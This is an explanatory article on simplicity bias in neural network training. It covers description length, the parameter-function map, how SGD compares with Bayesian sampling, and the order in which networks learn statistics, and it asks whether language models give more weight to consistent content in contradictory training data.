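# Simplicity bias in neural network training and whether language models favor consistent content

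## The question and the ideas it rests on

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained neural network to represent a simple function when many functions fit its data. Language models train on text that contradicts itself. Some of the statements in that text follow from a single rule, as correct sums follow from the rules of arithmetic. Others share no rule, so a model has to store each one separately, like the entries of a phone book. The question is whether a model trained on both kinds gives more weight to the statements that share a rule. If it does, a further question is whether simplicity is the reason or whether the frequency of the statements would explain the result just as well.

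### Networks, weights and log loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, puts it through layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step between them, and returns another list of numbers. Changing the weights changes the function the network computes. A large network has so many weights that many different settings of them will reproduce the same training set, and those settings can give different outputs for inputs outside it. The question is which of these settings training arrives at.

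Training usually works by gradient descent, starting from random weights. A program runs the network on some examples, scores the output with a single number (the loss), and computes for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more examples, without measuring simplicity at any step.

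A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining, the long first stage of its training, consists of next-token prediction over a very large body of text. The loss for each prediction, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 for a token given probability 1/2, 4 for a token given 1/16, and infinite for a token given zero. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss for the passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

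### From probabilities to bits

That sum is measured in bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could choose from, and adopted the word "bit" from J. W. Tukey. He also described how knowing a source's statistics saves space. Telegraphers already used a single dot for E, the most common English letter, and longer strings of dots and dashes for Q, X and Z.

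The telegraphers' trick relies on a general fact that Grünwald marks as the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. For any probability distribution P, there is a code that writes outcome z in −log₂ P(z) bits, rounded up, and any workable code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. If M outcomes are equally likely, each takes log₂ M bits, so one string out of sixteen takes 4 bits. A model's total log loss on a text is therefore the number of bits the text would occupy in a code built from the model's probabilities. A technique called arithmetic coding produces the actual file. In this sense, training a language model to predict text and training it to compress text are the same task. The count assumes that whoever unpacks the file already has the model, so it leaves out the bits needed to describe the model itself.

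### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-ins

Shannon's measure gives the number of bits needed to encode a message from a source with a known probability distribution, so it doesn't measure the complexity of a single object whose source is unknown. The Kolmogorov complexity of such an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts.

Grünwald illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly little more than a command to print the digits, which the program must contain in full. The third has about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern, and a code that gives short descriptions to sequences with that proportion compresses it to roughly 7,200 bits. Regular sequences are thus the compressible ones, and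 they are rare because there are few short descriptions: only two are one bit long, four are two bits long, and so on. The chance that a sequence of coin tosses can be compressed by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

Kolmogorov complexity is hard to improve on as a definition, but it can't be measured directly. It is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every object. It also depends on the programming language, although switching between two general-purpose languages provably changes it by no more than a constant that is the same for every object. That constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones.

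Researchers therefore use computable proxies. A common one is Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files, which reads a string from left to right and replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a pointer back to it. A short output shows that the string was regular, but some regular strings do not compress well. For example, a short program can print the digits of π to any length, yet Lempel-Ziv finds almost no regularity in them because they do not repeat in a way that pointers can capture. Grünwald accepts that any practical method will always fail to detect the regularity in some sequences. So a finding that networks favor functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity strictly applies to only one kind of regularity.

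### The two-part code

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down under a stated code. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned it into a rule for choosing between models: take the one under which the observed data has the shortest description. In the simplest version the description has two parts, and its length is

L(M) + L(D given M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model M and L(D given M) is the number of bits that describe the data D once the model is known. The second term is log loss again, summed over the data.

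Fitting a curve to a set of points shows the trade-off. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but its errors are large and take many bits to record. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 always passes through all n points, which leaves no errors to record, but its coefficients take many bits. The total is usually smallest for a curve in between. Grünwald presents preferring the shorter description as a strategy for learning from limited data. It is a good strategy even when the process behind the data is very complicated, so using it doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

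Rissanen's rule closely resembles an earlier proposal by Solomonoff, though accounts differ on whether Rissanen drew on it. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed setting the prior probability of a sequence by the length of the inputs that make a universal computer produce it. Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work in 1978 and was inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper, but according to the article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Rissanen himself says that he built on Solomonoff.

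When a neural network is trained by gradient descent on log loss, the training objective includes only the second term, not L(M). *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats a trained network as a learner that minimizes the whole sum. This assumes that something in the network or its training acts as a penalty on L(M). The assumption may be correct, but it is an empirical one and does not follow from the mathematics of log loss.

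The missing term, L(M), is also hard to measure. One must round a network's weights before writing them down, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts of the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) contains a proof that there are universal two-part codes, which do as well as any rival up to an additive constant, but this guarantee is weak when the dataset is small. A popular alternative is the prequential code length, which is the total log loss when each item is predicted by a model trained only on the items before it. The receiver can repeat the same training as the data arrives, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. The early predictions are poor, and the extra bits they require stand in for L(M).

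### Consistent and scattered content

Content is consistent when one shared rule can generate or predict statements across many documents, and scattered when the statements share no rule, so each must be stored separately. A small example quantifies the difference.

A training text might contain a thousand arithmetic problems, each appearing twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, an error generator draws each wrong answer at random from sixteen equally likely strings. Knowing one wrong answer doesn't help predict the next, so each takes 4 bits to encode, or 4,000 bits in all. In the other version, a single mistaken rule produces every wrong answer, so encoding all of them takes only the 60 bits needed to state the rule.

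The right answers follow a rule too. Call its length R bits; it is the same in both versions. There remains the matter of which answer appears on which occasion, and no rule of arithmetic settles that. Since each problem appears once each way, one bit per problem is enough to record which answer came first. (A code that ignored this and treated every occasion as a fresh coin toss would spend 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.)

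| Bits needed for | Random wrong answers | One wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for the right answers | R | R |
| The wrong answers | 4,000 | 60 |
| Which answer comes first | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | R + 5,000 | R + 1,060 |

The wrong rule saves 3,940 bits only because it covers so many problems. With ten problems, a list of random errors takes 40 bits, which is shorter than the rule. The two are the same length at fifteen problems. The list grows with each problem while the rule stays the same length, so the shortest description can change as data accumulates.

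A model can either store the wrong answer to a problem, which takes 4 bits of memory, or store nothing and spread its probability evenly over the sixteen strings, which adds 4 bits of log loss each time the answer appears. The total is the same for an answer that occurs once, so the random errors need not take up 4,000 bits of the model's memory. Storing a wrong answer lowers the total only if the same answer to that problem appears again.

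Rules have another advantage, which is that they extend to new cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a standard bound of this kind. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n randomly drawn examples, and that rule is k bits long. Then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

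(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is again because there are so few short rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit every example by luck. With a thousand problems and δ at 0.05, the bound is about 4.5 percent for the 60-bit rule but more than 100 percent for a 4,000-bit list, so it gives no guarantee for the list.

Simplicity favors true statements, if at all, only where the true ones share a rule and the false ones do not. The 60-bit rule gives the wrong answer to every problem, yet it allows as much compression as a correct rule of the same length would.

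### Three claims and a baseline

People use "simplicity bias" for three claims that are easy to run together.

One idea is that when many functions fit the training data, a neural network tends to end training with a simple one. Experimenters test this by looking at what the network does on inputs it never trained on.

Another idea is that networks learn simple things first. This claim is about the order of learning, so the trained network could still be as complicated as the data. For example, it might learn the rule for the right answers early, learn the many exceptions much later, and finish with both.

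The most important claim for language models is that they end up giving consistent content more weight than its frequency warrants. This claim concerns training data that contradicts itself. No function that returns a single answer per problem can fit such data, so the model has to divide its probability among the conflicting answers. The other two claims could be true of a network even if this one is false.

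What does frequency warrant? Suppose the right answer appears in a share f of cases and the model gives it probability q. Leaving aside the cost of saying which wrong answer appeared, the average log loss is

−f log₂ q − (1 − f) log₂(1 − q),

and a line of calculus, which Grünwald works through for a biased coin, shows that it is lowest when q equals f. This is frequency matching: the model gives each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training data, with no further preference. In the example f is 1/2, and a model that matches it pays 1 bit per answer. A model that leaned toward the right answers and gave them 0.8 would pay about 1.32. Pretraining pushes against such a lean.

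Frequency matching can still look like a preference for the truth. When the wrong answers are random, a model that matches frequencies and has not memorized individual errors gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each of the sixteen wrong strings 1/32. The right answer is then sixteen times as likely as any single wrong one, even though its probability exactly matches its share of the training data, because the wrong answers split the other half among them. When one wrong rule produces all the errors, the same model gives the right and wrong answers 1/2 each, and the apparent preference disappears. To show more than frequency matching, an experimenter has to add up the probability of all the wrong answers and find that the right one still exceeds its share.

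The bits saved by a shared rule do not alone explain such an excess. The shortest description of the text with random errors also gives the right answers a probability of one half, since "one of these sixteen, equally likely" is itself a very short description. If a model goes above one half, the cause must be something the two-part sum leaves out, such as the path training takes or the fact that it stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

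## Random networks that compute simple functions

The log loss contains no term for the length of the model, so if trained networks favor short descriptions, that bias must come from somewhere else. It might come from the architecture, if most settings of the weights compute simple functions even before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, tested this by drawing weights at random and recording which function the network computed.

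### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many weight settings produce the same function. When weights are drawn at random, the probability P(f) of a function f is the share of draws that produce it. If some functions take up far more of the weight space than others, a search through that space is more likely to find them.

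Estimating P(f) by counting requires a setting small enough for functions to recur. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one binary output. Its neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The seven inputs can form 128 patterns. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so 128 bits describe it completely. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

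If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats (the chance of one is below 1 in 10^18). But in a sample of that size, some functions appeared many times. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent, compared with 3 × 10^-39 if all were equally likely. Over all 2^128 ranks, it implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can confirm only the first ten or so. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

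The high-probability functions were all simple, in that their 128-bit strings had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the function's smallest Boolean expression and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on what Lempel-Ziv compression misses, though the measures differ in which regularities they detect.

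If we sampled functions uniformly instead of sampling weights, most would be complex. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so the number of strings with complexity K grows as 2^K. With an ideal compressor, about half of all functions have the maximum complexity, and most of the rest are only a few bits below it.

### Why probability falls with complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for input-output maps in general:

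P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here K̃(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The upper bound on a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

This is because probable outputs can be given short codes. Anyone with a description of the map can compute the probability P(f) of each output f and encode f in about −log₂ P(f) bits. That code and the description of the map are enough to reproduce f, so the shortest program for f can't be much longer than their combined length. A highly probable function therefore has low complexity, unless the map takes many bits to describe.

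The bound therefore requires that describing the map and the size of its input space take far fewer bits than describing f. The map must also be redundant, with many weight settings producing the same function, since otherwise the probabilities could not vary. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. But the strings in the toy system are only 128 bits long, and a program that defines the network could be about as long, so the bound is a guide there but is not guaranteed to hold. The bound also doesn't prove that a given map is biased, only that any bias will take this form, so the evidence for the bias itself comes from the sampling.

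The upper bound excludes functions that are both complex and common, but it allows functions that are simple and rare. Dingle and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that random draws will typically produce outputs close to the bound, but there may still be individual rules that a short program can express and a random network almost never computes.

Nobody can count functions this way in a large network. As a partial check, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled weights for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded only how it labeled 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Simpler labelings again tended to be more probable, using a measure of simplicity that estimates how densely the boundaries between labels are packed.

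### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

A trained network is not a random draw. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that stochastic gradient descent finds (SGD, the usual form, which uses a few examples at a time) with those that come from drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, the second procedure ends in a function f that fits S with probability

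P(f given S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior. The training set eliminates the functions that disagree with it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Such a learner would have the penalty on model length that is part of the two-part code but missing from the log loss. Here −log₂ P(f) takes the place of L(M), and it increases with the complexity of f if probabilities lie close to the bound. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to whether one can treat a trained network as minimizing the whole two-part sum.

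For each combination of network, dataset and optimizer, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts. They stopped each network once it labeled the whole training set correctly, then recorded its labels on a fixed test set. They counted networks with identical test labels as the same function. Sampling random weights until some fit the data would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The data included handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews.

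The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of functions, with low error and low complexity, held most of the probability, and SGD also found these functions most often. Even within this group, a function's posterior probability correlated well with the probability that SGD found it. This also held for Adam and several other variants of SGD, with slight differences between optimizers. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimizer makes second-order adjustments. However, their direct comparison covers only functions that the optimizer reached and relies on the infinite-width approximation.

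### Weakening the bias

Although the two procedures agree, some property of the architecture other than simplicity bias could be what makes networks generalize, meaning predict well on new inputs. Testing this requires changing the bias, which is hard with ReLU networks because changing the spread of the weights barely affects P(f).

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this by switching to tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. They kept the seven binary inputs, used ten layers of 40 neurons, and drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At σ = 1, the bias resembles that of a ReLU network. As σ increases, the network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens.

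They trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 input patterns, from 1,000 random starts each, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. On simple targets the σ = 8 networks made significantly more errors than the σ = 1 networks, but both did poorly on very complex targets. The σ = 8 networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target, whereas the function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler.

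The σ = 8 networks were still heavily biased by any ordinary standard. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. Suppose a single function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−αK). There are about 2^K functions at that level, so their combined probability is proportional to

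2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is nearly what Mingard and colleagues measured at σ = 1. When α is 0.9, functions at 128 bits are together about 7,000 times as likely as those near zero. So even a fairly small loss of bias means that a network that often computed simple functions will hardly ever compute them.

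They then predicted the outcome of training without using gradient descent. For each level of complexity, they took the few functions closest to the target and calculated (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. They multiplied this by the probability of the level to get a predicted distribution, which captured the main trends among the SGD-trained networks at both values of σ. Because changing σ also changes how gradient descent proceeds, this prediction is the strongest evidence in the paper that the starting bias produces the difference.

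The evidence for images is less direct. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more errors as σ or the number of layers grew. These systems were too large for the Bayesian calculation, so a change in how training proceeds could explain some of the effect.

### Networks found without gradient descent

One way to settle the matter is to train networks without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this with a procedure they call guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it labels every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. According to slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and the task was to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images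 after 2 to 32 training examples. The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that guessed at random would label 32 examples correctly only about once in four billion tries.

The networks they found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. This was not inevitable, since LeNet can fit the training examples and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that generalize well take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. According to the slides, the accuracies were comparable only between networks with similar normalized loss, and SGD did much better without that grouping.

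Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that guess and check matched SGD because Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make the network's outputs large too. Once such a network classifies its training examples correctly, the loss is already close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so training nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the examples. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number scales the outputs without changing which class the network predicts.

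With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein obtained average test accuracies of 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check under the original starting weights. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 percent and guess and check did not improve, so gradient descent adds a good deal. But even without gradient descent, random networks filtered by only 16 images got roughly two thirds of the way from chance (about 50 percent for two equally common digits) to a perfect score.

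How much credit gradient descent deserves for generalization depends on the size of the network. Peleg and Hein found that widening the network helped SGD and left guess and check mostly unchanged, while adding layers hurt both. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results for a simpler problem, recovering a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, assuming that all its rows are combinations of a few of them. As the network gets wider, guess and check deteriorates until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. Gradient descent still does well, so here it is provably necessary. As the network gets deeper, by contrast, guess and check improves until it is perfect. The width result applies to tanh and similar activation functions but not to ReLU, and the depth result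 applies only to networks with no nonlinear step.

For ReLU networks, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) reached a more favorable result, and its proof gives a concrete reason why simple functions take up so much of weight space. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the right function. If it is placed inside a larger network of width W and depth D, only the weights leading into its own neurons, about wWD of them, have to stay close to particular values. The other weights, which feed the idle neurons, can vary freely without changing the output. The smaller the network a function needs, the more weights are left free, and the volume of equivalent settings grows exponentially with the number of free weights.

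From this Madhow and Wang derive a guarantee for a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples. With high probability its error rate is at most of the order of

wdWD / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. If w is 5, d is 2, W is 100 and D is 5, the product is 5,000, whereas the large network has more than 40,000 weights. A weaker guarantee survives when someone has corrupted some of the training labels. The bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed number of examples it becomes useless once the network is wide enough. It is therefore compatible with the failure of very wide networks that Alexander and colleagues proved in their own setting.

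The architecture has a simplicity bias before training, and in small systems that bias is strong enough to produce generalization without gradient descent. The claim that gradient descent contributes only small corrections has much weaker support. It held in the 2020 comparison, but Peleg and Hein object that the comparison's infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks, and in their own finite networks the correction exceeded 13 percentage points.

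### How much of the starting point survives

Even a strong initial bias matters only if training preserves it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights in ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. Under SGD with a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although every version fit more than 99.5 percent of the training data. The gap was essentially unchanged when training was extended to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data).

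With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. It disappeared under a well-tuned SGD recipe with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, and accuracy reached 94.2 percent. So a trained network can depend heavily on its starting weights or not at all, depending on the training recipe, and the best-performing recipes remove this dependence.

The experiment shows that a trained network's bias can't be inferred directly from the random network's, but it does not show that good training erases the architecture's simplicity bias. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the weights, and their networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and so cancels much of the effect of weight scale on the function computed. The scale probably mattered mainly by changing how fast training could move the weights.

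### When a bias toward simplicity helps

No bias helps on every problem. In the seven-input system with 64 patterns in the training set, there are 2^64 ways to label the other 64. For any one unseen pattern, exactly half of these labelings assign a 1, so any prediction is right in half the cases. By this no-free-lunch theorem, the σ = 1 network, the σ = 8 network and the learner that picks at random all have an average accuracy of 50 percent over all targets. When the σ = 1 network does better than chance on simple targets, it has to do worse than chance on others, but the loss is spread over so many complex targets that it is hardly noticeable on any one.

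A bias toward simple functions therefore helps only to the extent that the data are simple. The theorem weights all labelings equally, and almost all of them look random, but the data people collect come from processes with some structure. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), among others, argue that one generic bias of this sort can suit many kinds of real-world data, which would explain why the transformer now dominates in language, vision and speech.

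Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested how generic the transformer's bias is. They replaced its fixed nonlinear functions with adjustable curves, fitted the curves to one task, froze them, and retrained the network from scratch. On English text and computer code, this produced small but consistent gains that largely carried over from one dataset to another. Networks with fitted curves also learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast. On some algorithmic tasks, they generalized to new cases on which the standard transformer made errors despite fitting its training data perfectly. The gains on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks rarely transferred, and a network adapted to one such task often did worse than the standard design on another.

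Standard transformers thus seem reasonably well matched to language but poorly matched to some very short algorithms. Addition, for example, has a brief description in any programming language, but transformers don't learn it easily. The one-sided bound allows for this, because a rule can be simple by Kolmogorov's measure and still be uncommon among the functions a given network computes.

### From truth tables to text

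The Boolean experiments support the idea that when training data don't determine an answer, a network's answer tends to follow a simple rule, even though the loss doesn't reward simplicity. A language model's training data often leave answers undetermined, for example by including the sums of some pairs of numbers but not others.

In the experiments on Boolean functions and in guess and check, the bias chose among functions that matched every training label. No function can do that for a corpus that contradicts itself. One can extend the Bayesian picture to such a corpus by letting each function assign probabilities to answers and scoring it by log loss. But the starting bias is then a fixed number of bits, while the loss grows with the corpus. In the arithmetic example, a model that gave the right answers a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5 had about 0.32 bits more loss per answer, so a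 starting advantage of 100 bits would be gone after about 310 answers. On a large corpus, a model with this kind of simplicity bias therefore still ends up matching frequencies.

Scale is another obstacle. Researchers can sample the functions of a network with 128 possible inputs, but no comparable count exists for a language model, whose possible inputs are all the texts that fit in its context window. Mingard and colleagues write that the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases from the optimizer, in addition to the simplicity bias that networks have before training. If so, training matters more for text than it does for the small network, where a calculation that ignores gradient descent predicts most of the result.

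## The order in which networks pick up statistics

Gradient descent passes through many intermediate functions before it reaches the final one, so experimenters can test a network at any point in training to see whether it learns simple things first. "Simple" here describes what the network uses from its training data, and low-order statistics, such as averages and pairwise correlations, count as simple. A statistic's order is the number of quantities one must look at together to see it. The average brightness of one pixel across all photographs of frogs is first-order, the tendency of two pixels to brighten together is second-order, and a pattern that shows only in three or more pixels at once is higher-order.

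In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjectured that a network learning to classify inputs first uses their averages, then pairwise correlations, then higher-order structure. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

### From one neuron to deep image networks

They began with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes with a straight boundary. When they expanded its gradient as a series, the first term contained only the average input of each class. The next term added the covariance, which records how much each input value varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A later term added fourth-order statistics. During training, the boundary therefore first followed the difference between the class averages, then corrected for the covariance, and then moved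 toward the boundary that separates the classes perfectly. It stayed straight throughout, so the information that set its direction became more complicated while the function itself did not.

The derivation doesn't apply even to two-layer networks. For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues instead made imitations (clones) of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the crudest clone, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each of the ten classes and drew images from it. These images have the right averages and covariances but no other structure. They made two better clones with image generators, then trained the same 18-layer network on the real photographs and on each clone, from the same starting weights, and always tested it on real photographs.

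The network trained on Gaussian images matched the test accuracy of the one trained on photographs for about 50 steps, which at 128 images per step cover about an eighth of the training set. During those steps, nothing in the photographs beyond averages and covariances affected test accuracy. Networks trained on the two better clones matched the photograph-trained network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same order appeared in four other architectures. It also appeared in a network that started from weights pretrained on a larger photograph collection, so random starting weights are not the cause.

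The evidence is strongest for the claim that networks learn second-order statistics before higher-order ones. Refinetti and colleagues could not build a clone for each order, because no distribution can have the correct statistics up to the third order, for example, and no structure beyond it. The image generators add many kinds of higher-order structure at once.

### Deleting and swapping statistics

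In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. If a network uses only low-order statistics, deleting all other structure from an image should not hurt its performance, and replacing one class's low-order statistics with another's should change its prediction.

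To remove structure, they drew images from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random distribution with the chosen statistics. When the averages and covariances are fixed, this is the Gaussian again. For a first-order version, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in photographs of that class. The synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like frogs or trucks to a human.

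To swap statistics, they edited real photographs with the formula

T(x) = A(x − m₁) + m₂,

where x is the image, m₁ and m₂ are the average images of the old and new classes, and A is a matrix that converts the old covariance into the new one. Among all edits that do this, the formula changes the images least on average. A milder edit that adjusts only first-order statistics, applied to a photograph of a Pekinese to match the goldfish class, darkens the grass slightly and reddens the fur, and the picture still plainly shows a dog.

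Belrose and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the new class. A network that ignored the edits would score far below the chance level of 10 percent. Every architecture scored well above chance early in training, and ConvNeXt exceeded 40 percent on the covariance edits after 1,024 of its 65,536 steps.

On the maximum-entropy images, accuracy rose early and then fell, often to below chance by the end, while the loss fell and then rose. Accuracy peaked sooner and at a lower level on first-order images than on second-order ones. On some datasets, some networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. The later decline was slight for handwritten digits, probably because synthetic digits with the right averages and covariances look realistic. For photographs of house numbers, no network ever beat chance on the first-order versions.

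### Token pairs as correlations

Belrose and colleagues proved that token frequencies are the text equivalent of statistics such as average brightness in images. Suppose the vocabulary is "apple" and "pear", and each position in a text gets two digits, 1,0 for "apple" and 0,1 for "pear". Then "apple apple pear" becomes 1,0,1,0,0,1. The average of one digit over many texts gives the probability of a particular word at a particular position. The product of two digits is 1 only if both words are present, so its average gives the probability of the pair. In general, a kth-order statistic of the digits is the frequency of some combination of k tokens.

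An n-gram is a run of n tokens, called a unigram for one token and a bigram for two. Belrose and colleagues generated maximum-entropy text from unigram and bigram frequencies, so each token in the bigram text depended only on the token before it. They then measured Pythia's log loss on this text. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and public copies saved throughout training. The loss reached a low between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of a text while processing it. In the largest model, the loss on later tokens of a sequence began to drop below the loss on earlier ones around the time of the second fall, but this evidence is only correlational.

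Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order on real sentences. They examined more than 1,400 saved models, including some from two non-transformer architectures. They measured how closely each model's probabilities tracked the frequencies of n-grams, runs of one to five words, in its training data. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to five. As training went on, the larger models' probabilities diverged more from the frequencies of short runs than the smaller models' did.

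Counting becomes impractical for longer runs, because most of them never recur. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided this problem by using a transformer in which n layers can combine at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens. They used versions with two, four and six layers to make clones of a collection of children's stories, with interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens respectively. The three-token clone contains stretches such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

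Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories. Its loss on the 3-token clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps, and its loss on the 9-token clone leveled off after about 30,000. Its loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at 100,000. A small model trained on next-token prediction showed the same pattern, and its low-order losses were flat after 500 steps. The clones are imperfect, since the researchers made them by altering real stories one token at a time and could not rule out leftover correlations.

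### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is a separate claim about learning order. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and networks tend to fit the slow waves first. "Frequency" here means how fast the function oscillates, not how often something occurs in the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that spectral bias concerns the function a network has learned, whereas the distributional bias concerns the statistics of the data, and that neither is a straightforward generalization of the other. The perceptron illustrates the difference, since its boundary stayed straight while it used statistics of higher and higher order.

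### Does a network keep what it learned first?

By the end of training, networks often scored below chance on the synthetic images they had once classified well. This is evidence against the idea that networks keep or prefer what they learn first, so we may not be able to infer much about a finished model from the order in which it learned.

For language models, the rise in loss on bigram text is harder to interpret, because it would occur even if a model retained everything it had learned about bigrams. The bigram model that generated the text has the lowest possible average loss on it, so a model that also uses the longer patterns of real English, which the text lacks, will have a higher loss. Belrose and colleagues speculate that later features displace the early ones and that larger models have room to keep both.

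To see what remained of bigram prediction in trained models, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze a model and searched for a small subset of its weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when all the others (apart from the token embeddings and some scaling weights) were set to zero. About ten million weights were enough, regardless of the model's size. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, the predictions from a subset of 0.17 percent of the weights had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

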